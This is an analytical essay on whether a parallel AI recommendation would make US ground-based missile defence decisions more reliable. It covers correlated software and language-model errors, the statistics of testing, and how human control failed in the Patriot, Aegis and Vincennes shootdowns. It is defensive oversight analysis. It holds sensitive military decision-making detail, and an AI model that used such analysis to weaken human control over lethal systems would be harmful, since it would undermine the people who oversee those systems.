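The organisers do not intend the software to give orders. Ohlund explained that an air battle manager cannot order a space or cyber operation, but can prepare the options for a general who has that authority. He wants computers to do that preparation. The parallel proposal would have a similar role.

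### Lockheed Martin's prototype for Guam

The closest published example from missile defence is a prototype for the defence of Guam. Lockheed Martin (2026) claims in a press release of 26 August that it demonstrated the prototype in a simulated Guam environment at an Army laboratory in Fort Bliss, Texas. The Army had asked companies for proposals in June and invited Lockheed Martin to the second phase of its evaluation.

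Lockheed Martin says the prototype merges data from several defence systems, including Aegis, into one picture, then follows hundreds of tracks and recommends a weapon for each threat. The company calls the method AI-driven "algorithmic shot selection informed by thousands of simulations". This could mean a model trained on simulated battles, a table of results calculated in advance, or simulations that run during the attack. The company does not specify which, and each would fail in different ways.

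The press release says the prototype met "all demonstration criteria", but does not list them, give an error rate or compare the prototype with a trained crew. The heading "Fielded in one week" refers to installing the software in the laboratory, and soldiers on Guam are not using it.

Guam also poses a different problem from the example, which involves a single ICBM. In a large raid on Guam, an operator working through documents, phone calls and manual calculations could easily fall behind, so there is a good case for software that assigns weapons. With a single ICBM, the difficulty is telling which object is the warhead.

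### Golden Dome's leaders on speed

Golden Dome's leaders present AI mainly as a way to decide faster. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reported that senior military leaders saw a key role for AI in the programme's command system.

La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*, an Argentine article from September, reports remarks that the Pentagon published in April. In it, Major General Mark Piper of NORAD argues for replacing isolated systems that work at human speed with an automated network that can detect threats and respond in milliseconds. Edwards (2026), in *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome*, quotes General Guetlein's April promise of a shield that is "layered, integrated, and automated". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, named AI among the technologies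 the shield would use. These statements of intent come without test results.

The value of a faster decision depends on the missile's phase of flight. The Space Force plans to demonstrate interceptors in orbit in 2028, and some of these are meant to hit missiles while their engines are still burning, so a defender using them would not have time for a long discussion. GMD has a window of about 19 minutes, so saving a few seconds would matter much less than identifying the warhead correctly.

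### What does not carry over to an ICBM

The software in the DASH trials was faster than people who planned largely by hand, but GMD crews already have fire-control software that recommends options. A fair test would compare the parallel proposal with that software, and the proposal might be hardly any faster.

The trials also gave the people and software being tested the most important numbers. In DASH 3, the briefing spreadsheets listed each weapon's probability of defeating a given target, and both could treat these figures as correct. Nobody has such dependable figures for GMD. A tool that plans well with the probabilities it is given can still give bad advice if they are wrong.

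A DASH plan counted as "valid" if it passed an assessment, and these plans were not tested by firing weapons either. That standard is sensible when the assessors know from experience how aircraft and weapons perform, as air forces do from daily flying, repeated exercises and long records of combat. No country has ever intercepted an ICBM in combat, so experts judging a GMD plan would rely on the same few tests and simulations as the software.

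The problem of missing factors probably does carry over. The software in DASH 2 did not account for clouds, which every pilot knows about. An aid in the example might leave out the sun's position or the charged gas left by a nuclear explosion. Developers could look for such omissions by running the aid on recorded tracks from missile tests and on GMD exercises, with no connection to the live system. Experienced crews could then check its plans without time pressure. This would show how often the aid breaks a rule or leaves out something important, but not whether the interceptors would hit.

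## Whether a second, parallel recommendation makes the decision more reliable

GMD's fire-control software already recommends shots to the crew at Fort Greely. Adding the AI's plan is worthwhile only if the crew makes fewer errors with both recommendations than with its procedure alone.

### What "parallel" means

An AI component works in parallel with the procedure when it prepares its own course of action while the crew carries out the usual steps, no step waits for that course of action or uses it as an input, and people receive it as advice. It is easy to confuse this with four other arrangements, which GMD already has in some form:

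| Arrangement | What the AI would do | What GMD already has |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel proposal | Suggest a plan while the procedure runs | Nothing published |
| Backup | Take over if the crew or its software failed | A second crew that can run the whole mission |
| Check in series | Confirm a step before the next one could start | The second soldier who confirms "weapons free" |
| Veto | Stop a launch, but never start one | The ground safety device |
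| Replacement | Do a step that people no longer do | Software that calculates the firing solution |

The way two recommendations are combined determines which errors become rarer. Suppose two devices each detect 99 per cent of real attacks and raise a false alarm for 1 per cent of harmless events, and their errors are independent. If a response requires both alarms, as with a check in series, false alarms fall to 0.01 per cent, but detection also falls to 98 per cent. If either alarm is enough, detection rises to 99.99 per cent, but false alarms rise to almost 2 per cent. A parallel recommendation comes with neither rule, so unless somebody has written one down beforehand, the crew has to choose, and different crews may choose differently.

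### The four combinations of fire and hold

| Procedure | AI | What a rule would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | Fire | Whether agreement changes anything, such as letting the crew skip a check or use fewer interceptors |
| Fire | Hold | Whether the launch sequence continues while someone examines the AI's reasons, and for how long |
| Hold | Fire | Whether the AI's plan is reason enough to ask for weapons free, and who may ask |
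| Hold | Hold | Who keeps watching, and what new data would reopen the question |

A rule for handling the two recommendations may still be needed when both are to fire, because people tend to feel more confident when recommendations match, and whether that confidence is justified depends on why they match. A recommendation to hold fire also needs a stated reason, because it could mean that the missile is no threat, that better radar data is a few minutes away or that the program lacked the data to plan a shot.

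When two programs run side by side, a system can often handle disagreement between them by switching to a safe state. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) gives two examples. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps. If their outputs differ by more than a set threshold, the system disconnects after a short delay, and the pilots can land safely using backup procedures. On the railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

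In missile defence, neither firing nor holding fire is safe, so there is no equivalent of stopping at a red signal. Under weapons free, however, the launch sequence continues by default, so a crew that spends two minutes discussing a disagreement has in practice followed the procedure's recommendation.

By minute 7 the crew probably has permission to fire, so the two recommendations are more likely to disagree about which object to aim at than about whether to shoot. Someone then has to choose between them. *The Framework That Survives Bad Models* (2025) reports arbitration rates for clinical trials in which two readers grade each patient's data and an arbitrator settles disagreements. With two human readers, 49 per cent of cases needed arbitration, compared with 60 per cent when the second reader was an AI. Bringing in another human reader for those disputed cases cut arbitration to 39 per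 cent. The rates for missile tracks could be very different, and a missile crew has less time than a hospital to wait for a third opinion. GMD's other crew, in Colorado, could arbitrate, but it uses the same fire-control software.

### The argument that the proposal cannot do harm

A supporter of the parallel proposal could argue that it is safe to add even if nobody knows how good it is:

1. The procedure runs unchanged.
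2. The aid only adds information.
3. People may ignore it.

On this argument, good advice helps and bad advice does no harm, because the crew can ignore it. This has some mathematical support, since decision theorists have proved that information cannot lower the expected result for someone who weighs it correctly and uses no time or other resources to get it. But reading a proposal takes time, and to weigh it correctly the crew would need to know how often the AI is wrong and whether it tends to be wrong in the same cases as the official recommendation.

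The premise that people can ignore the aid concerns the operators' control over the decision. The other two premises concern reliability, and both are less certain than they seem.

### How advice can change the procedure

Adding a second screen does not change the written steps, but people may carry them out less carefully. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters used AI to help evaluate CVs. Those given high-quality AI examined the CVs less carefully and performed worse than those given a deliberately imperfect version. A better aid can therefore produce worse results if its quality leads people to check less.

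Habits can also change over months. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) follows radiologists after a hospital system introduced AI to detect blood clots in lung scans. Over time, the radiologists disagreed substantially less often with the AI when it reported a clot. They may have learned when the AI was right or started looking less carefully, and the fall in disagreement alone cannot show which. Either way, their readings had become less independent of the AI's. GMD crews might change in the same way, because they would use the aid in hundreds of exercises before any real attack.

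Some developers want the procedure to change. McDowell and colleagues, the Army researchers who described COA-GPT, expect AI to merge planning steps or run them at the same time, which would greatly shorten planning. That is a reasonable aim for an overworked staff, but once commanders rewrite the procedure around the tool, the two no longer run in parallel. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut et al., 2023), a study for the US State Department, lists loss of skill and shorter decision times among the ways AI could increase nuclear risk. Both could happen even if the crew's written procedure stayed the same.

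### When extra information makes an answer worse

Wrong information can replace a correct judgement. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians assessed cases of throat disease without help and then again with an AI's answer. The experiment covered 800 assessments:

| AI's answer | Assessments | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
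| Correct | 536 | 94 | 15 |
| Incorrect | 264 | 5 | 28 |

The aid was useful on average, as 99 assessments improved and 43 got worse. If clinicians always responded at these rates, an aid would need to be right in only about 37 per cent of cases to do more good than harm. The second look may explain some of the changes, because people sometimes correct themselves without help. Still, clinicians abandoned 28 correct assessments after a wrong answer from the AI, which contradicts the premise that an aid only adds information. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports a much larger effect from another experiment, in which wrong suggestions from a supposed AI cut radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent.

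Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise with 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, with small checks by the researchers, so some of the data may be wrong. The results also varied widely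 between experiments.

The comparison with people alone favours the parallel proposal, but it applies only loosely to GMD crews, who already work with software.

### One alarm, two alarms and a shared cause

An officer might reasonably treat a second alarm as strong confirmation that an attack is real, but its strength as evidence depends heavily on whether the two alarms share causes of error. The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real system.

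Suppose that one alert in 10,000 is a real attack, where an alert is any event that the sensors pick out for examination. A warning device detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of harmless events. In a million alerts:

- 100 are real attacks, and the device raises an alarm for 99 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the device raises an alarm for 9,999 of them.

So only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, which gives a single alarm about a 1 per cent chance of being real. The device is accurate, but harmless events are so much more common than attacks that false alarms far outnumber real ones.

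If a second device has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, both devices raise an alarm for 98 of the 100 attacks (0.99 × 99) and for 100 of the harmless events (0.01 × 9,999). Of these 198 double alarms, 98 are real, so the chance of a real attack rises to about 50 per cent when both devices raise an alarm.

Finally, suppose that a tenth of each device's false alarms come from a cause that affects both, such as a faulty satellite track. The shared cause then sets off both devices in 0.1 per cent of harmless events, which is about 1,000 false double alarms. The devices' separate faults, at 0.9 per cent each, produce another 81 by chance (0.009 × 0.009 × 999,900). With 98 real double alarms and 1,081 false ones, the chance that a double alarm signals a real attack is about 8 per cent.

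In general, let π be the share of alerts that are real attacks, d the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and s the share of false alarms with a common cause. The chance that a double alarm is real is approximately:

πd² ÷ (πd² + (1 − π) × [sf + ((1 − s)f)²])

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | False double alarms per million alerts | Chance that a double alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
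| 0% | 100 | 50% |
| 1% | 198 | 33% |
| 10% | 1,081 | 8% |
| 50% | 5,024 | 2% |
| 100% | 9,999 | 1% |

A small shared cause matters so much because independent errors rarely coincide. In the 10 per cent case, 90 per cent of each device's false alarms are independent, but they coincide in only 81 of the 1,081 false double alarms.

The Hwasong-15 alert is atypical. By minute 7, two kinds of sensor have probably confirmed the missile, so the AI's agreement that it is real adds little. It is still unclear which object is the warhead, and shared errors also matter in identifying it.

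Suppose six objects are flying together and one of them is the warhead. Fire control and the AI each pick the warhead half the time, independently of each other. If their wrong picks are spread evenly over the five decoys, both pick the warhead 25 per cent of the time and both pick the same decoy 5 per cent of the time. When they agree, they are therefore right in 25 cases out of 30, or 83 per cent. But if one decoy is so convincing that every wrong pick falls on it, they agree on that decoy as often as on the warhead. When they agree, they are then right only 50 per cent of the time, the same as either one alone.

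### Why the two recommendations would share errors

A common-cause failure is one fault that makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail together. The parallel proposal and the official recommendation would have several opportunities for this:

- Both depend on the same satellites and radars. The radar at Clear even classifies objects before either program receives its data.
- Both may start from the same C2BMC track, so an error in merging the sensor data would mislead both.
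- Engineers' beliefs about North Korean decoys influence GMD's threat databases, and would also influence the simulations used to train the AI. If those beliefs are wrong, both programs will look for the wrong features.
- False data from an attacker, or exercise data like that behind the 1979 alarm, could enter the network ahead of both programs.

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, explain why software is harder to duplicate safely than hardware. Engineers can put redundant electronic parts in separate boxes with separate power supplies, which makes it reasonable to expect their physical faults to be independent. Software errors come from people's reasoning, and two people can reason wrongly in the same way. The two NASA researchers divide the chance of a joint failure into an independent part and a correction:

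P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + [P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)]

The correction in the square brackets is zero only if the failures are independent. In one of their examples, three programs run once a second and vote, and each fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two programs fail on the same run during an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

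### Programs that failed together

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence with a simplified version of the task in the example. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program for a hypothetical anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone from the same written specification, and each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it.

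They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

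The students had made some of the same mistakes. A program could check whether three points lay on a straight line by calculating the angle they formed, which would be 0 or 180 degrees if they did. More than one student forgot about 180 degrees. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson concluded that such mistakes came from gaps in the students' knowledge, not from the specification.

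Supporters of the method criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. They had acknowledged in their original paper that most of the programmers had little professional experience, that the programs were short, and that the result might not extend to other tasks. They claimed only that using several programs might be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it was useless.

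Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding tools as the programmers. They accepted 48 programs, written in three programming languages by tools from several companies. Two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake, made by many programs, was to draw the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

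This experiment also shows that redundancy can help. When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, compared with 419 for the worst group of three. The other two programs in a group could outvote a single faulty one, but the group still failed if two of its programs came from programmers who had misunderstood the circle.

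The parallel proposal would offer less protection than these groups because it provides only a second recommendation, so there is no majority if the two disagree.

### Correlated errors between AI models

A second AI model added to check the first may repeat its mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Models from the same company made especially similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so replacing both models with more accurate ones may not make them more independent.

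When models share errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent of the time. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select that answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

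These results are a good reason not to treat several language models as independent sources. They are less relevant to the example, where the AI's classifier would work beside a fire-control program that seems to follow fixed rules. Two methods this different may well make different mistakes, but nobody has published a measurement of this for missile defence, and using different methods would not help if both started from the same bad track.

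Developers could measure the overlap directly. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes a test for medicine in which clinicians and a model receive the same cases, with known answers, and researchers count how often both fail together. The test has not yet been tried in a working clinic, and it would have to be repeated after every software change. The paper also reports that breast lesions that are hard for radiologists to diagnose tend to be hard for AI too, which is a reason not to expect people and machines to fail entirely independently.

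### How many trials it would take

Suppose the AI passes every test. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication and might think it never happens, and advises using it for more than 30 cases.

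To show with 95 per cent confidence that the AI fails less than once in 1,000 attacks, testers would therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If it failed once, they would need about 4,700 trials in total. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that 95 per cent confidence means an AI with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. This is different from a 95 per cent chance that the AI is good enough.

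Showing that two recommendations rarely fail together takes even more trials. If the procedure and the AI each fail once in 100 cases, and their failures are independent, both would fail on the same case once in 10,000. Confirming a joint failure rate that low would take about 30,000 trials of both on the same cases. Butler and Finelli consider a more extreme case, a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Even testing 10,000 copies at once, they would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

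Running enough trials may be easier than making them representative. At $200 million each, 3,000 flight tests would cost $600 billion, so most trials would have to use recorded or simulated data. Recorded launches could help to test a warning aid. At the usual 6 to 20 missiles per shift, satellite crews would collect 3,000 launches in 150 to 500 shifts. These recordings would show how often the aid raised false alarms over ordinary rockets, but not how often it missed a ballistic missile attack on the United States, because there has never been one.

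Trials can also be less informative when they are too similar. A developer who runs 3,000 trials with slightly different launch angles has thoroughly tested only one scenario, and if the first trial doesn't include a particular decoy, none of the others will. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined the safety system of a nuclear power plant and found that assuming independent tests can make reliability estimates "extremely optimistic". *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) raises another problem, which is that developers may already have adjusted a system to pass the test.

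Finally, the trials have to include the crew, because the AI's advice affects the outcome only by influencing what people do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* recommends testing AI for nuclear command with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. At half an hour each, 3,000 such exercises would take 1,500 hours. Several crews could complete them over a few years, provided the software did not change.

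### Simulation, formal verification and a narrower task

When real trials are scarce, simulation is a good way to find programming errors. Knight and Leveson's million simulated cases exposed faults that 200 acceptance tests had missed. But they had a trusted program to supply the right answer for each case. For an ICBM with decoys, 3,000 simulated successes would support a claim only about the decoys that the simulation's designers had imagined.

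Formal verification avoids sampling. A verification program checks mathematically whether any permitted input could make the software break a stated rule. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) contrasts these absolute proofs with statistical certification, which can only bound the probability of failure and always leaves some chance that the bound is wrong. The paper's statistical method is so cautious that it would take about 1.5 million trials without a failure, rather than 3,000, to support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000.

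In the example, developers might be able to prove that the AI never assigns an interceptor held in reserve, or never proposes a launch after the last useful moment. They could not prove that it always picks the warhead, because nobody can write down exactly how a warhead's radar echo differs from that of every possible decoy. If a rule is ambiguous, a proof that the software follows one reading would also not show that this reading was intended. Ron and colleagues traced some of their failures to an ambiguous instruction about angles.

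Giving the AI a narrower task would make testing and proof easier. It could leave the choice of target to the crew and fire control, and only check their plan for errors, such as a silo that isn't ready or a launch time that is too late. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that people and AI tended to do better together when they divided the work, but this result was exploratory and does not show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

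Developers could also reduce the shared causes. Knight and Leveson recommend learning from hardware designers, who look for ways parts could fail together and change the design to prevent them. For example, if the AI used the Clear radar's original measurements, a mistake in the radar's classification could not mislead it, although a fault in the radar itself still could. The AI would then give a better second opinion on which object is the warhead, which a program that only checks silos and launch times cannot help identify.

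## Whether the operators stay in control when procedure and AI disagree

Suppose GMD fire control picks one object as the warhead and the AI picks another. The crew controls the choice only if it can judge the two recommendations for itself and then act on its judgement. As a working definition, this takes four conditions:

- Time to judge: the crew can examine a recommendation before the software acts on it.
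- Information that does not come from the aid: the crew can check the recommendation against another source, such as a radar operator on the telephone.
- Authority to refuse: crew members may reject the recommendation.
- A practised alternative: they have rehearsed what to do instead.

Keeping a human in the loop guarantees only that someone has the authority to refuse a recommendation. A soldier counts as in the loop even with only ten seconds to approve a shot, or with no evidence except the screen that displays the recommendation. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as a psychologist working with the Army's air defences. He writes that the Pentagon requires "positive human control" but has never clearly defined it, and that officials consider the requirement met with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

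Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) gives the example of a medical treatment machine that often halted with poorly explained error messages and required the operator to press P to proceed. The messages rarely meant anything, so operators got used to pressing P dozens or hundreds of times a day. One operator restarted the machine several times without knowing that it was delivering repeated overdoses. The operator approved every restart but had no usable information from the machine on which to refuse.

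### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

The best-documented failures of this kind in missile defence involve Patriot, the US Army's mobile system against aircraft and shorter-range missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the manufacturer, Raytheon, has described Patriot as having automated operations with a "man-in-the-loop (human) override", although a person who can only override the system is "on the loop" rather than "in the loop".

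During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that as the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq was known to have.

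The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, which the cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft were using. The crew had about one minute to decide, and fired.

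They had the authority to hold fire, but little information or training to help them use it. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The Army's training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not focus on recognising false alarms. Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed.

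In the Tornado shootdown, the crew's procedure and the computer gave the same wrong answer. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but listed the rules, the classification criteria and the training among eight contributory factors.

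The second aircraft, about ten days later, was a US Navy F/A-18. Hawley explains that after the first accident, commanders had put their launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before any shot. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the ballistic missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

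The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not aborted the engagement after the launch. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair and attributes it to hindsight. A GMD crew member could make the same kind of mistake, because "weapons free" there also allows the software to launch without a further command, and the crew member might take the order as permission to continue comparing plans.

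The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, found that the accidents generally involved a chain of failures. It counted 41,000 coalition flights and only nine engagements of hostile ballistic missiles, so even a very low error rate could produce a fatal mistake. The board still judged the missile defence a substantial success, because Patriot crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened defended areas and none of the missiles did any damage. It criticised the "largely automatic" operating protocol and how operators were trained to trust the software, and it recommended giving operators more control.

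Giving operators more control takes more than adding an approval button. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) report in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot at a wrongly identified track. Breaking Defense quotes a description of this situation as "the illusion of human judgment".

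### How the Navy uses similar software

Like Patriot, the Navy's shipboard air and missile defence system, Aegis, can identify tracks, alert the crew to threats, or fire by itself unless someone intervenes. Kahn and colleagues compare the two because the Army and Navy have organised people around similar software in different ways. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode.

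A Navy training manual from 1991 also tells crews that their IFF equipment may be faulty. It advises them to send as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that doesn't reply. If time is short, however, they must assume the contact is an enemy. A crew following that rule with one minute to decide might well have fired at the Tornado too.

The Navy's approach has failed in other ways. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Aegis correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacker would. They had about four minutes from when the aircraft appeared on radar to when the decision to fire was made, and were fighting Iranian boats at the same time.

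Investigators for Congress and the Navy blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", the tendency to interpret evidence to fit an attack that people already expect. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) puts more weight on the design of the display, which did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The crew had to compare altitude readings taken at different times, in their heads or on scratch pads. In the 1970s, an engineer with combat experience had argued unsuccessfully for a display that showed this. Another possible cause is that Aegis gave the airliner a new track number without alerting the crew. By the time they asked about the old number, it belonged to a US Navy aircraft that was landing elsewhere.

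A more recent accident involved different faults. In December 2024, during attacks by Yemen's Houthi forces, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and narrowly missed another. Both aviators in the first jet ejected safely. The jets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown", and the ship's crew believed they were cruise missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system and data link had been failing for weeks. The sailors on watch did not know the IFF was out of order, and calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

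Investigators called the captain's decision to shoot "wrong when measured against the totality of information available". They also found that the ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with its carrier group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also cites a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser, which in Navy usage means colleagues did not challenge the mistake firmly enough.

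| Aircraft | Time to judge | Information from another source | Authority to refuse | Practised alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | About a minute | No IFF reply and no wider air picture | Yes | Little training on false alarms |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Very short | Not enough to expose the false track in time | Yes | A new standby rule, which the director misapplied |
| Iranian airliner, 1988 | About four minutes | Correct altitude data, but hard to interpret | Yes | Limited experience of Aegis under stress |
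| F/A-18, 2024 | A few minutes | IFF and data link faulty | Yes, but cease-fire calls had no effect | Little recent practice with the carrier group |

In all four cases somebody had the authority to refuse, but that did not prevent the accident. The table covers only accidents, however. When an officer refuses correctly, as Petrov did in 1983, there is no accident to investigate, so the table cannot show how often people catch a machine's errors. It also cannot show whether the Army's or the Navy's approach is safer, because there are so few cases and the conditions differed so much. It does suggest that sharing responsibility for identification among several people is not enough if they lack working sensors or do not challenge each other.

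### Experiments on taking a machine's advice

Accident investigators have to infer why a crew trusted or doubted its equipment, whereas experimenters can give different people the same task and change only the advice.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer that also monitored the instruments and recommended actions. When the computer did not report an event, these students responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students working without it. When the computer recommended a wrong action, they followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it and they knew the instruments were reliable. Students are not a trained missile crew, but the result shows that giving people independent information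 does not ensure that they use it.

People's trust also depends on what they know about AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course might therefore leave a crew in the group most likely to trust AI too much. This is a tentative inference, since the participants were members of the public who faced no real attack.

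Evidence from serving officers would be more relevant. Wood and colleagues cite Lushenko's 2026 empirical analysis of how AI affects decision-making in the US military, but it concerns strategic-level decisions, so it cannot establish how a crew at a console would behave with minutes to act.

Wood and colleagues also list action bias, the tendency to prefer doing something over waiting, among the biases that decision aids may strengthen. If the AI recommended holding fire, action bias could make a missile crew more likely to fire, while automation bias could make it more likely to follow the advice. An experimenter would have to test both wrong recommendations to hold and wrong recommendations to fire, because a crew that resists the first might still accept the second.

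### The AI recommends holding fire

Suppose that at minute 7 the crew has permission to fire at the Hwasong-15's warhead, but the AI recommends holding because its classifier rates the selected object as a decoy. The estimated last useful shot is at minute 24. The crew can use the time until then to judge only if somebody interrupts the software, because the launch sequence otherwise continues under weapons free.

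The crew can interrupt a launch, for example with the "cease fire" order or the switches that block launch signals. But an interruption leaves less time for another attempt after a miss. Delaying the first shot from minute 8 to minute 11 would cut that time from about seven minutes to four.

Independent information is harder to get. The crew can confirm by telephone that the missile is real, but this does not help it decide which object carries the warhead. To decide that, it would need the radar's original measurements and someone who could interpret them within a couple of minutes. Otherwise, the crew is just choosing whichever of the two programs it trusts more.

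Staying in control also requires a practised response to the AI's objection. GMD crews have rehearsed firing and stopping, but the AI in this example is new, so they may never have rehearsed a short pause with a fixed end. Without that practice, a crew might hold fire for too long or ignore the AI entirely. As a compromise, the crew could fire two interceptors at the object fire control selected, then spend the next few minutes examining the objection before firing more. If the AI turned out to be right, they would have lost two interceptors instead of four and could aim the next ones at the other object.

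### The AI recommends firing before radar confirmation

In this case, an infrared satellite has reported the launch, no radar has confirmed it, and the AI already recommends firing four interceptors at the missile. This can happen only if the recommendation arrives before minute 7 or the radar track is late.

Here the crew is in a much better position to refuse. The weapons are still on hold, so nothing launches unless someone acts. Waiting for radar is part of the routine, and GMD normally relies on a radar track to aim its interceptors, so the crew loses little by insisting on the second sensor.

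The missing radar report is the independent information the crew needs. The AI might give a confidence of 99 per cent, but if it calculated that figure from the same infrared data, the figure is not a second source. A display that showed only the percentage would not show this.

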